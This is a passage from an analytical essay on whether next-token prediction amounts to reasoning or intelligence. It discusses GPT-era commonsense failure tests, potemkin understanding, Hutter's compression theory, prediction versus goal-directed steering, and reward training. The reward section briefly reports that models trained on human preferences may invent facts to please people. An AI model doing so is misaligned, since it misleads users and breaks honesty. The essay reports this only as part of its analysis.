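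Liu and colleagues also suggest that language models copy the human picture of the world rather than the world itself. They cite an estimate that human senses take in about a billion bits per second, while human behaviour expresses only about ten bits per second. People must therefore work with a greatly simplified picture, which ends up in their writing. This interpretation doesn't follow from the theorem, but it fits the orbit experiments well. A model trained on astronomy books from Kepler's lifetime could predict their text very well without any law of gravity, because the people who wrote them didn't have one.

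If this is right, it supports New Savanna's objection that Sutskever conflates the world with people's ideas about it. But some text depends directly on the world. To predict a table of measurements that nobody has yet explained, a model would need to capture regularities that no writer knew about.

### When is a coarse picture enough?

Vafa and colleagues' taxi paper includes a theorem about when prediction guarantees a world model. It covers worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as a board game or a street map. Suppose that after every legal sequence, a model gives some probability to each legal next token and none to the illegal ones. Then it can produce all the legal sequences and no others, because a sequence is legal if every step in it is legal.

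The theorem covers only the model's output, so it doesn't guarantee any particular internal representation. Even a lookup table could satisfy it. It also applies only if the predictions are right after every sequence, and nearly right predictions can be surprisingly weak evidence that a model has learned how the world works.

The paper illustrates this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the whole board is full. A move is illegal only if the column is already full. A model could have no information about the board and give each column a probability of 1/7 every time. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, its moves are still legal in more than 99 per cent of positions, because the columns start to fill up only near the end of the game.

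So prediction forces a model to distinguish two situations only if they lead to different text often enough in training for the model to learn the difference. If nobody takes detours, for example, a model can predict routes just as well with an inaccurate map. A model can also predict well with a less detailed picture of the world when it can get the same information more easily elsewhere, as the Keplerian models did from their long record of past positions.

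A model can ignore fewer distinctions when predicting ordinary writing than when predicting a list of taxi rides. People write about closed roads, wrong turns and outdated maps. Their choice of words also depends on much more than which words are allowed. Two Othello boards with the same legal moves are interchangeable for predicting the next move if the players choose at random, but a strong player would often choose differently on each. A model that treated the two boards as the same would predict that player's moves less well. The more varied the text and the more reasons writers have for their choices, the fewer distinctions a good predictor can ignore.

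People also get by with a rough picture of the world. Yildirim and Paul point out that a rough idea of how objects move is enough for most everyday purposes. Few New Yorkers could draw an accurate map of Manhattan, and few readers could calculate the force on a planet. To match people on every text, a machine would need a picture of the world about as detailed as theirs and about as reliable when something unexpected happens.

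## What would count as a failure?

A machine with a less reliable picture of the world than a person's will sometimes write things that a person wouldn't. People who argue about what such mistakes prove are often talking about different kinds of failure:

- A poor prediction gives too little probability to what people write. Most people ended Jacobs and Grobol's sentence about a man who feared bees with "hive", while the best model preferred "swarm". Nothing is wrong with "swarm" except that few people wrote it.
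- A missing fact is a gap in what the machine has learned. In The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (2020), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reports that GPT-2 continued "I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent" with "Creole", although it got Greek right for Athens.
- A wrong inference goes astray even though the text supplies everything the machine needs. Given that everyone in Springfield loves Susan and that Peter lives in Springfield, GPT-2 once concluded that he obviously didn't love her.
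- An error that no person would make is strange as well as wrong. Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), describes a version of GPT-3 working out when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again. A new cow takes nine months to be born, it reasoned, so the answer was nine months.

The same answer can be a good prediction and a bad inference, because we judge a prediction by what people write and an inference by whether it follows from its premises. In the syllogism described earlier, most people wrongly conclude that no artists are chemists. A machine that predicts this answer has predicted well. If it also treats the conclusion as valid, it makes the same reasoning error people do.

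Errors that no person would make are the most direct evidence about whether a machine reasons as people do. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, the psychologist Steven Pinker distinguishes whether a system can match a human feat from whether it works like the human mind. An aeroplane, for example, flies differently from a bird. He treats GPT-3's failures of common sense as evidence about how it works. That evidence would still be informative if GPT-3 outscored people overall.

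### The prompts that GPT-3 failed

In a 2020 essay, Marcus gave GPT-2 the openings of short, everyday texts to complete. When two trophies were on a table and another was added, GPT-2 gave the total as five. For four plates with one cookie each, it gave 24. It correctly named the language spoken in Athens, Rome, Rio de Janeiro and Shanghai, but did so for only one of five places that its training text probably mentioned less often. Marcus concluded that GPT-2 had no idea what it was talking about and that it was time to consider other approaches.

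He was partly answering Sutskever, who had told *The New Yorker* that perfectly predicting the next word would be equivalent to understanding. But GPT-2's mistakes don't test that claim, because its predictions were far from perfect. Most people would presumably continue the trophy prompt with "three", so "five" was a poor prediction as well as a wrong sum. Sutskever's argument would lead us to expect bad reasoning and bad prediction to occur together.

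OpenAI released GPT-3 a few months later. Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, list 157 tests from August 2020 in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. OpenAI hadn't given them access, so an acquaintance ran the tests. They graded a continuation a success if it was reasonable, a failure if it was clearly unreasonable, and flawed if it was nearly right or barely possible.

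| Opening | GPT-3's continuation | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| You absent-mindedly pour bleach into your cranberry juice and drink it | You are in the hospital now | Success |
| The same | You take two big gulps, and it tastes OK | Flawed |
| You pour in grape juice instead of bleach | You are now dead | Failure |
| Your dining table is too wide for the doorway | You cut the door in half and remove the top | Failure |
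| The same | You take the table apart | Success |

Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers from GPT-3. They call these totals "essentially meaningless", and they are right. They wrote the prompts to be difficult and tried them first on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They dropped any prompt that got a reasonable answer there, and kept no record of how many they dropped. The remaining prompts show that GPT-3 could make absurd mistakes, but not how often it made them.

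The tests didn't measure prediction either. One opening came from a Thomas Mann story in which a dog chases a hare. In Mann's next sentence, the dog shoots past while the hare escapes. GPT-3 instead wrote that the dog gave a despairing howl, and Marcus and Davis graded this a success because it made sense. That is a fair way to grade storytelling, but nobody recorded what probability GPT-3 gave to Mann's words.

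### A wrong answer or a likely continuation?

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *My Bet* (2022). He gave a newer version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed and six that the original GPT-3 had failed. By his count, it got five to seven of the nine right, depending on how strictly he graded, and 4.5 of the six.

Alexander also disputed some of the grading. Marcus had counted it as an error when GPT-2 continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", because people in Trenton, New Jersey, mostly speak English. Alexander pointed out that Americans don't tell each other, in English, that they are fluent in English, so someone who mentions being fluent in a language probably means another one. When he changed the opening to "If someone grew up in Trenton, their first language is most likely", the newer GPT-3 answered "English".

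For *Humans vs. Gary Marcus vs. Slate Star Codex*, Surge AI, a company that supplies human evaluations to language-model developers, asked its workers to continue five of the disputed openings. In one, a lawyer due in court has badly stained suit trousers and a clean, stylish bathing suit. Marcus had called it a failure when GPT-3 sent the lawyer to court in the bathing suit. Of 15 people, seven chose trousers, six chose the bathing suit and two avoided the question. A third of the answers to the opening about languages named an unexpected language, such as Dothraki from *Game of Thrones*.

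If those 15 people were typical, a predictor that matched people perfectly would give the bathing suit a probability of 40 per cent. By Marcus's standard, it would fail this question four times in ten. The six people who gave that answer knew how to dress for court but were mostly joking, and a good predictor has to assign some probability to jokes.

The sample is tiny, and Surge AI's customers would probably welcome the result. The company also didn't test the grape juice example, where GPT-3's answer is harder to explain as a joke. But the experiment shows that a grader can't tell how well a machine predicts what people write by asking what a sensible person would do.

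### The five-year-old and the bet

Alexander also tried the questions on a five-year-old. According to *Gary Marcus*, an archive page of passages from Alexander's blog, she scored 73 per cent and GPT-3 63 per cent. Alexander argued that young children think the same way adults do, only less well, and asked whether she could model the world.

These percentages match 11 and 9.5 out of 15, so he probably used the 15 prompts from his earlier post. In that case, the gap between one child and one model was a question and a half, too small to tell us much about which was better. The questions also favoured the child, because an earlier model had got them all wrong. Still, anyone who thinks a few silly answers prove that GPT-3 had no model of the world has to explain why the child's silly answers don't prove the same about her.

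Marcus replied that newer models had fixed some of his examples but not the general problem. Davis objected that Alexander had retested only the prompts that older models got wrong. Suppose a model answers every question correctly half the time, at random. If we retest the questions it failed, it will get about half of them right without having improved. Retesting only the failures also misses any questions that the model used to get right and now gets wrong. Davis reran the full set and found a more modest improvement, with fewer absurd answers and some corrections, but also some new mistakes.

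GPT-4 then got all 15 right, as *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023) reports. The prompts were famous by then, and commenters on the post suspected that GPT-4 had been trained on them. One commenter replied that blog posts about the prompts mostly repeated GPT-3's bad answers, which wouldn't help a model that merely copied. But Marcus and Davis had explained how to get the table through the door, and Alexander had published several good answers. Someone gave a better response by trying a couple of altered versions and finding that GPT-4 did just as well.

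The same doubt applies to other published failures. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) discusses a critic named Smith, who asked GPT-3 whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with your eyes closed. Its answers included yes, no, and "Do you have a TV?" A retest in March 2022 produced sensible answers. People outside the company could not easily tell whether the model had improved generally or had learned the answer to that question.

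Alexander's bet was about image generators. He had complained that OpenAI's DALL-E 2 muddled requests with several parts, and he predicted that later models would soon handle them. A reader called Vitor thought this would require a real model of the world. They agreed on five prompts, such as a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, the best available model got three of the five exactly right, with ten attempts at each.

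Alexander declared victory within three months, using Google's Imagen, but Marcus objected that so few examples proved little. In 2025, Alexander declared victory again after OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded. Marcus suggested that the prompts might have entered the training data by then. Alexander answered that GPT-4o could also handle new prompts of about the same difficulty.

So Alexander's forecast was right, and the particular errors Marcus listed didn't last. But this doesn't show that making models larger or training them to predict text was enough. The newer GPT-3 had also gone through post-training, and GPT-4o differed from DALL-E 2 in much more than size.

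### Unable, or not showing it?

Both answers about the dining table came from GPT-3, which Marcus and Davis ran at two settings for most prompts. When it always chose the most probable next token, its answer was to saw the door in half. With some randomness added, its answer was to take the table apart. GPT-3 therefore gave some probability to a sensible solution that didn't appear under the first setting.

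A prompt's wording can also hide an ability, as may have happened on LAMBADA. Gwern's *GPT-3* explains that people give the model a task by putting examples or instructions in the prompt. One of Marcus's prompts had neither. Its narrator leaves a set of keys in a pub, and it ends "I went home. My keys are now". The newer GPT-3 put the keys in a purse, as a storyteller might. When Alexander rewrote the prompt as a question and answer, the model answered that the keys were on the table in the bar.

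Blaming the wording for a wrong answer can go too far. Alexander had tried another wording in between, and GPT-3 answered that the keys would be gone. An experimenter who keeps rewording a question until the right answer appears will see reasoning even in a system that only guesses. The wording that worked is evidence of an ability only if it also works on new questions.

A fair comparison gives people and machines the same conditions:

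- They need the same instructions. If people know they are taking a reasoning test, the prompt should tell the model so too.
- They need similar practice. People have answered exam questions for years, so a few solved examples in the prompt don't give a model an unfair advantage. People who have never guessed tokens need some practice at that.
- They need comparable time to think. A commenter on the GPT-4 post observed that the model often solved a problem when it could work through it in writing but failed when it had to answer immediately. Comparing that immediate answer with the work of a person who has a pencil and ten minutes mostly measures the pencil and the ten minutes.
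- They need the same memory aids. A model can look back at the whole passage, so people should be able to reread it.

None of this removes the difference between what a person has read and what a model was trained on. A model may have been trained on a thousand web pages about a puzzle, so the test also needs new material.

### Correct definitions, wrong examples

Some odd errors persist even when the instructions are clear. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It explained the scheme correctly, but when it had to use it, it produced words that didn't rhyme. When asked about those words, it recognised that they didn't rhyme. The researchers call such failures potemkins, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

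Exams work for people because, according to a researcher quoted in Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, understanding in people is "a prerequisite for the ability to generate the correct text". Mancoridis and colleagues add that people misunderstand things in a few regular ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a teacher needs only a few questions to find out.

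To make this exact, let f be somebody's interpretation of a concept, which labels every possible example or definition x as valid (1) or invalid (0). Let f* be the correct interpretation. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if, for every interpretation f that a person might have,

f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S ⇒ f = f*

A person who gets all the keystone questions right must therefore understand the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if it gets them all right but still misinterprets the concept.

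In the main experiment, the keystone was a correct definition. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were right. The researchers then tested whether the models could use the concepts they had defined correctly. The models misjudged about 28 per cent of examples, where guessing would get 50 per cent wrong. They also failed 40 per cent of the time both when writing examples and when editing them. The paper reports the 28 per cent as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate, so that guessing scores 1.

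The researchers also asked each model to judge examples it had written. On average, the models contradicted themselves 11 per cent of the time. The rate was 32 per cent for GPT-4o but under 2 per cent for o3-mini, a model with extra training in reasoning. So this kind of incoherence isn't inevitable in language models.

*Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a review on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study has no human scores for comparison. The reviewer also complains that doubling the error rates makes them look worse, but wrongly halves the figures for writing and editing, which Mancoridis and colleagues hadn't doubled. Despite these objections, the reviewer accepts the results as some evidence that the models generalise badly, and doubts that people would do as poorly.

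The lack of human scores is the most serious problem, because the definition of a potemkin depends on how people can and can't misunderstand a concept. The researchers respond only with examples of mistakes that, they say, people who understood the concept wouldn't make. This is convincing for rhymes, but less so for deciding whether a Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias, since the researchers needed behavioural scientists to supply those answers. They did try a stricter keystone that also required several correct judgements, and the models' later performance improved only modestly.

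A model can also make an error unlike a person's for a mundane reason. One commenter on the GPT-4 post attributes the original GPT-3's trouble with rhyme to tokens, which hide the spelling of words. A model might therefore have the right concept of an ABAB poem and still struggle to find a rhyme. That would be a real difference from people, but a smaller one than having an incoherent concept.

Potemkins don't show that a machine can predict as well as people without understanding. Many books define a rhyme scheme and then print a poem that uses it. A model that can't use its own definition will predict the rhyming words worse than an attentive reader does, so it doesn't predict every text as well as people do.

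### Can anyone refute the claim?

To refute the claim that predicting text as well as people do requires reasoning, someone has to find a system that predicts that well without reasoning. Finding more mistakes isn't enough. The risk is that people on both sides can explain away whatever they find.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, find this problem in a related idea. They divide the scaling hypothesis, which links a model's ability to the computing power used in training it, into two versions. In the weak version, a model's loss falls as a power of the computing power C:

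loss = a × Cᵏ

where a is a constant and k is a negative number. Early studies of several kinds of task put k between −0.07 and −0.35, so ten times the computing power would cut the loss by between 15 and 55 per cent. Researchers can refute this by training a larger model and finding that its loss doesn't fall as predicted. They should expect the curve to flatten eventually in any case, as the loss approaches the entropy of the text.

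The strong version adds that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that nobody can refute this in its present form, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. If a model can't do something, a supporter can always say a larger one will.

An ability can also seem to emerge suddenly because of how researchers score it. Suppose a model's accuracy on each digit of a five-digit answer rises steadily from 50 to 90 per cent. If its errors are independent, the share of fully correct answers jumps from 3 to 59 per cent. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin want researchers to use several measures, register their predictions before the experiment, and explain why a test designed for people should measure the same thing in a machine.

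The claim about prediction and reasoning is easier to test, because it involves no forecast about future models. But its supporters can similarly explain away counterexamples. Whenever a good predictor reasons badly, they can say that it must predict some other text badly, and nobody can check every text. Sceptics can explain away evidence too. Marcus attributed the newer models' progress to "richer parroting of larger corpora", an explanation someone could give for any improvement. Alexander admits that fixing Marcus's examples doesn't prove Marcus wrong.

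Both sides could say in advance what would count as a failure. Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find "lots of" reasoning failures within a day of getting full access to GPT-4. That bet is too easy to win, because it sets no failure rate and makes no comparison with people. A better test, suggested in the post about GPT-4, is for him to supply a set of prompts that GPT-4 fails on and GPT-5 would mostly still fail on. Alexander's prediction, made before GPT-4 came out, at least specified a number of situations, a failure rate and a human comparison. He gave a 30 per cent chance that Marcus would still be able to find three fairly normal situations in which the best language models make ridiculous errors more than half the time and a teenager wouldn't.

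### A test that could count

A good test would start with newly written passages in which the next word depends on an inference. For example:

Nadia put the theatre tickets in her blue coat. Her brother borrowed the blue coat. That evening, the tickets were with

Most people should expect "him". In an altered version, the brother borrows her red coat, and the answer becomes "her". Suppose people give the right word a probability of 0.8 in both versions, while a machine gives it 0.8 in the original and 0.2 in the altered one. The machine's loss is then 0.32 bits on the original, the same as people's, but 2.32 bits on the altered version. If this happened across hundreds of pairs, the machine would have matched people on the original passages without making the inference. It might have relied on aSimpler pattern, for instance that things in stories usually end up with whoever was mentioned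 last.

The test would have to avoid the weaknesses of the earlier ones. The researchers would write the passages after the model's training had ended and keep them private. They wouldn't discard passages because a similar model got them right. They would collect people's predictions under the same conditions as the model's, and say beforehand how large a gap would count as a failure. The model should be trained only to predict text, since post-training could supply the missing reasoning or disturb predictions that had been good.

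Supporters could correctly reply that the machine never matched people on every text, because the altered passages are texts too. If reasoning means only giving the right answers, the strictest version of the claim is close to true by definition, and no experiment could refute it. In practice, though, people infer reasoning from good predictions on a sample. The experiment could show that this inference is unsafe even when the sample is new and full of passages that call for reasoning.

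The model that predicted orbits without learning Newton's law came close to this pattern, since it predicted well and failed when the task changed. But the researchers didn't measure how well people predict orbits, or whether people would have handled the change any better.

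## Is prediction all there is to intelligence?

A machine that passed the test with the theatre tickets would have shown that it can make both predictions and inferences. Whether it would also be intelligent depends on whether intelligence involves anything besides prediction. Some researchers think it doesn't, or that anything else it involves ultimately comes from prediction. This view has several versions, which make quite different claims.

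### From Hawkins to Hutter

Jeff Hawkins, an engineer and brain researcher, claims that the brain is a memory that constantly predicts what it will sense next. If you walk downstairs in the dark and the last step isn't there, you notice at once, because your brain expected it. Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens (2025) point out in *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction* that Hawkins also thinks the brain stores relationships among objects and has to locate itself among them. He could be right about brains even if other systems were intelligent in some other way.

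Tjøstheim and Stephens had earlier made a broader claim, that accurate prediction approximates intelligence. Accuracy here combines trueness, which is how close the predictions are to the right answer on average, and precision, which is how tightly they cluster. A forecast of "some kind of weather tomorrow" is true but too imprecise to be useful. Tjøstheim and Stephens count a system as generally intelligent only if it can carry accurate predictions from one context to another. Poth and colleagues give the example of New Caledonian crows, which can bend a wire into a hook to reach food when they have no ready-made tool.

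Poth and colleagues also mention Gamez, who thinks that a system's intelligence can be measured by accurately measuring how well it predicts. Whether this works depends heavily on what the system has to predict. GPT-Neo-125M predicted tokens in random web text better than all sixty people who played the guessing game, but hardly anyone would call it more intelligent than they were.

In *What is Intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas (2025), a researcher at Google, makes the most sweeping version of the claim. He writes in the preface that it has become plausible that prediction "really is the whole story", and he thinks it may even explain life. He recalls that nobody expected an excellent next-word predictor to turn out to be a real AI, and says this seems to have happened in 2021 with Google's model LaMDA. But he defines intelligence as the ability to model, predict and influence one's future.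 Influencing the future is not obviously a kind of prediction, so he needs an argument that it is.

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter treats prediction as one part of intelligence and the pursuit of goals as the other. He explains this in *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, a page about the Hutter Prize, a contest he funds for programs that compress part of Wikipedia. He considers an agent intelligent if it can achieve its goals in many different environments.

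The predictive part of his theory uses compression. If a model M gives some data X the probability P(X | M), then storing the model and the data together takes

total length = L(M) + log₂ [1 / P(X | M)]

where L(M) is the length of the model in bits. The second term is the model's total log loss, so better predictions make the file shorter. The first term penalises a model that just stores the data. One of Hutter's examples is the first 1,000 decimal digits of π. They look random, and someone who treats them as random needs 3.32 bits for each, or about 3,320 in all. Someone who recognises them can store a program that calculates π. If that program takes 1,000 bits, the total falls to 1,000, and the program also gives the next digit.

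Predictions alone don't tell an agent what to do. For that, Hutter adds decision theory. After a history h, the agent should choose the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(x | h, a) × U(x)

where x runs over the possible outcomes and U(x) is how much the agent values each one. In Hutter's ideal agent, P combines the predictions of every program that could have produced the history, and each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. No computer can calculate this exactly, partly because no general method can determine which programs will ever finish running.

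Two people can make the same prediction and be right to act differently. Suppose two walkers agree that the chance of rain is 30 per cent. Carrying an umbrella reduces each walker's comfort by 1 unit. Getting wet reduces the first walker's comfort by 10 units, so she loses 3 on average without an umbrella and should take one. Getting wet reduces the second walker's comfort by only 2 units, so he loses 0.6 on average without an umbrella and should leave his at home.

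Even so, Hutter thinks that a program that can restore the missing words in a text as well as a person should count as having the same understanding. He also expects most people to agree that a program that exceeded human performance on the Wikipedia file was a general intelligence. The evidence about average scores counts against this. The record on the page is about 116 megabytes for a one-gigabyte file, including the program itself, or 0.93 bits per character. Cover and King's bettors did worse on their text, at about 1.3, though the comparison is unfair because the Wikipedia file contains a lot of formatting code that is easier to predict than prose. Still, nobody considers the winning programs general intelligences.

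### A job, not a species

People who doubt that language models think often call them just next-token predictors. Scott Alexander replies in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that this confuses the process that shaped a system with what the system does when it thinks.

Alexander compares training with evolution. Natural selection shaped people to survive and reproduce, but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction. Evolution also equipped people to learn from experience, and Alexander thinks the most powerful way to learn is to predict what one will sense next. A child learns to add partly because adding helps her predict the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". Alexander admits that this is an oversimplification. But once the child has learned, she just adds, and doesn't feel she is predicting anything. Similarly, training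 a model to predict tokens may produce a method of addition inside it, or a set of facts about tigers.

One of his examples comes from researchers at Anthropic, who studied how Claude predicts where a line of text will end. To do this, Claude has to track how many characters the line already contains. It represents the count as a position on a twisted curve in six dimensions, and compares it with the expected length of a line by a kind of rotation. Using a separate internal feature for every possible count might take 100 features, and models can't control the value of a single feature finely enough to represent the count with just one. Claude is therefore using geometry to predict the next token, much as other models use clocks for addition.

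Alexander's argument is a good answer to the claim that language models "just" predict text. It also separates the claim that training on prediction produces intelligence from the claim that intelligence consists of prediction. The first could be true even if the second is false. Natural selection produced wings, but flying isn't a kind of natural selection. The argument doesn't show how well a particular model thinks or how similar its methods are to ours.

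### Predicting and steering

Poth and colleagues argue that prediction matters because it helps an animal control what happens to it. They give the example of a tick on a plant. When the tick smells butyric acid, which mammals give off, it lets go and will probably land on the mammal. If it misses, it has to use a lot of energy climbing back up. A better estimate of where the smell is coming from helps the tick only because the tick acts on it. An accurate prediction can also come too late to be useful, as when an animal works out where food is after a rival has eaten it.

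*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides the work of intelligence more sharply into predicting what will happen and steering towards a chosen outcome. The stock market is good at predicting share prices, and the chess program Stockfish is good at steering games towards checkmate. Good predictors with the same information tend to agree, because there is only one reality to check them against. But two skilled generals on opposite sides of a war may expect the same things to happen next and still steer towards opposite results. The result each general wants corresponds to the U in Hutter's formula, which better forecasts don't determine.

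Many supporters of the prediction view reply by appealing to predictive processing, the theory that the brain's basic task is to reduce the errors in its predictions. A brain can do this by changing its predictions or by changing the world. If you expect to be warm but are cold, you can revise your expectation or put on a coat. On this account, action is a way of making predictions come true, so control needs no separate principle. Poth and colleagues interpret even a thermostat's setting as a prediction, which the heating then makes true.

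But a setting of 20 degrees doesn't work like an ordinary prediction. If the room is at 12 degrees on a cold morning, the prediction is false, yet the controller heats the room instead of lowering the setting to 12. An ordinary forecast should change when it doesn't match the facts. When a "prediction" stays fixed and the system changes the facts to match it, most people call it a goal. The theory may still be a good account of how brains work, but it includes goals under another name.

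A predictor can steer towards a goal if somebody connects it to the world. Imagine a program that shows a language model the record of a chess game, labelled as one that a grandmaster won, and plays whichever next move the model gives the highest probability. The model only predicts, but the program as a whole steers towards checkmate. The goal comes from the label rather than the prediction, since the program would steer towards defeat with the same model if the label said that the grandmaster lost.

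Poth and colleagues also doubt that systems trained on fixed data can adapt as animals do. A ballet dancer who takes up salsa can draw on a trained sense of balance and timing. A language model trained on many books about dance can describe the steps, but it has never felt a partner's lead. The researchers also describe a network that had learned to identify photographs of animals by detecting the blurry backgrounds common in close-up portraits, and so failed on pictures without them.

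These warnings about transferring a skill to new circumstances are fair. But Poth and colleagues also say that AI systems produce an output for each input and do nothing afterwards, which describes a bare predictor better than the systems people now use. OpenAI trained its o3 and o4-mini models to reason about when and how to use tools. A model that runs a program and uses the result to select its next action is interacting with its surroundings, even if those are files and web pages.

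### What people would write and what is true

A text predictor is trained to give high probability to what people would write, whether or not it is true. For much of training this makes little difference, because learning facts, such as that people in Athens speak Greek, also improves prediction. But after that, much of what the model has left to learn is which myths people repeat, which mistakes they make and which questions they avoid. Learning this improves its predictions without making its answers any truer.

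Predicting text can keep a model from giving an answer it has. For example, a model trained on text from before October 2026 might somehow have worked out a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991. Someone then asks it to continue the sentence "The proof of the local smoothing conjecture is as follows". In the training text, a failed attempt or a comment that nobody had a proof would usually come next, so a good predictor would write something like that instead of the proof.

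Clever prompting might not help. If the prompt says that the text comes from a textbook published in 2050, the model has to predict what follows such a claim in text written before 2026, which is usually fiction. Training the model on example questions with good answers changes whose words it predicts, but an honest expert in early 2026 would also have said that the problem was open.

This is a serious objection to treating a text predictor's output as a record of everything it has learned, but it doesn't show that the information is missing from the model. The Othello model only produced lists of moves, and researchers still found a representation of the board inside it. The objection also has less force against prediction in general. When a brain predicts its senses, or a model predicts a telescope's readings, observations of the world correct its errors. The gap between prediction and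 truth is widest when the target is what people believe. So someone who thinks that intelligence is prediction can accept the objection, as long as they don't mean only predicting text.

### Theories that go against the data

Another objection is that intelligence can produce explanations that nobody has thought of. Felin and Holweg argue in *Theory Is All You Need* that AI's predictions are largely "backward-looking and imitative" because they come from past data. People, by contrast, form theories about causes and use them to look for data that don't exist yet. Felin and Holweg think new knowledge often depends on a mismatch between what somebody believes and what the existing data support, which they call "data–belief asymmetry".

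Their main example is heavier-than-air flight. Before 1903, attempts to build powered flying machines had failed, and a forecaster who relied on that record would have advised the Wright brothers not to try. The brothers had ideas about why earlier machines had failed. They built a wind tunnel to test wing shapes, which gave them data that no earlier record contained.

The strength of this objection to the prediction view depends on which data the forecaster uses. The record of failed flying machines was discouraging, but birds are heavier than air and they fly. Agüera y Arcas points out that people had understood the basic physics of flight since Bernoulli's equation in the eighteenth century. A predictor that combined these facts might have given flight better odds than one that used only the record of failures. In Hutter's terms, a good theory is a short program that accounts for a lot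 of data, so a search for the shortest total length favors good theories.

The need to predict well isn't always a strong enough reason to look for a deeper explanation. Kepler's models of planetary orbits predicted better with an ellipse than they would have with the law of gravity. Someone who never looks for cases where the ellipse fails can keep predicting very well without the deeper explanation.

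### Watching and doing

Experiments are valuable because even perfect prediction of observations can't always show what causes what. Two different causal explanations can lead to exactly the same observations.

Suppose a hospital's records list only whether each patient received a treatment and whether they recovered. Half the patients received it. In one possible world, doctors chose those patients by tossing a coin, and the treatment works. In the other, the treatment does nothing, but doctors gave it only to patients with mild cases, who were more likely to recover anyway.

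| | Treatment works | Treatment does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery among treated patients | 80% | 80% |
| Recovery among untreated patients | 50% | 50% |
| Recovery if doctors treat everyone | 80% | 65% |

A predictor trained on these records would do equally well in either world. It would correctly give a treated patient an 80 per cent chance of recovery. But the records can't show whether treating everyone would raise the recovery rate to 80 per cent or leave it at 65. Neither more records of the same kind nor a larger model would help.

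Text is richer than these records, because people also write about their experiments. If a medical journal reports that researchers assigned the treatment by coin toss and that 80 per cent of the treated patients recovered, a model trained on the journal can learn what the treatment does without treating anyone. People learn most of their medicine the same way. A model may also be able to use what it has learned about similar drugs. So a system trained only on text can sometimes learn about causes.

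Reports of experiments cover only what somebody has tried, though. A good predictor can give odds on the plausible effects of a new treatment, but someone has to run the trial to find out which ones occur. Yudkowsky and Soares use this to argue that very good prediction needs steering. To predict some part of the physical world, you may have to design an experiment, build the equipment and change the plan when you discover that you need stronger magnets. Even choosing what to think about next is steering. If they are right, a system that predicted everything as well as possible would have to do much more than predict.

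### What reward adds

Developers already train models to do more than predict text. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* (2024) describes the method that OpenAI used to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT:

1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person chooses the better one.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to predict how much people will like an answer.
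3. Training adjusts the language model's parameters so that it becomes more likely to write answers with high scores.

For mathematics and programming, a computer can often replace the human judge. The model makes many attempts at a problem, and a program checks whether the answer is right, the code runs or the proof is valid. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the others less likely. If 2 of 16 attempts succeed, training reinforces those 2, even if they use a method nobody has written down. Developers can also reward each correct step, not just the final answer, and The New Atlantis reports that this made a model better at mathematical reasoning.

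Learning from reward differs from text prediction because the model writes the text itself and is judged on how good that text is, rather than on whether it matches what a person has already written. People rarely give the valid conclusion to the syllogism about artists and chemists, so a perfect predictor of their answers would rarely give it either. A model rewarded for valid conclusions would learn to give it nearly every time, which would make it better at logic but worse at predicting those people's answers.

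Reward also addresses two of the earlier objections, at least in part. It gives the model a goal, and it favours true answers over popular ones if the checker is reliable. This is less certain when people judge the answers. The New Atlantis notes that models trained on human preferences may invent facts likely to please people. GPT-4 scored 90 per cent on an economics exam before this training and 77 per cent after it, although its results across a wide range of tests were about the same.

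### A proof from October 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension. Waves can pile up sharply in one place, as light does at the focus of a lens. According to the conjecture, the most extreme focusing can only be brief, so at a typical moment there is much less of it than in the worst case. The proof also settles two other famous problems in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture, because both follow from local smoothing.

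OpenAI published the result on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The argument depends on a new auxiliary differential equation, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (张, 2026). The models produced the proof on 18 October, and by the next day there was a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

The models had learned from existing mathematics, as mathematicians do, but there was no proof for them to imitate, so Felin and Holweg's phrase "backward-looking and imitative" doesn't describe what they did well. Evidently, new knowledge doesn't require a human to think of the central idea.

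But the proof is weak evidence about what prediction can do by itself, because systems like this don't rely on prediction alone. OpenAI reported that an earlier proof, which disproved a conjecture in geometry, came from a general-purpose reasoning model rather than a system trained specifically for mathematics. That makes it less likely that such results depend on special mathematical training, but it doesn't show how much the model learned by predicting text and how much it learned afterwards.

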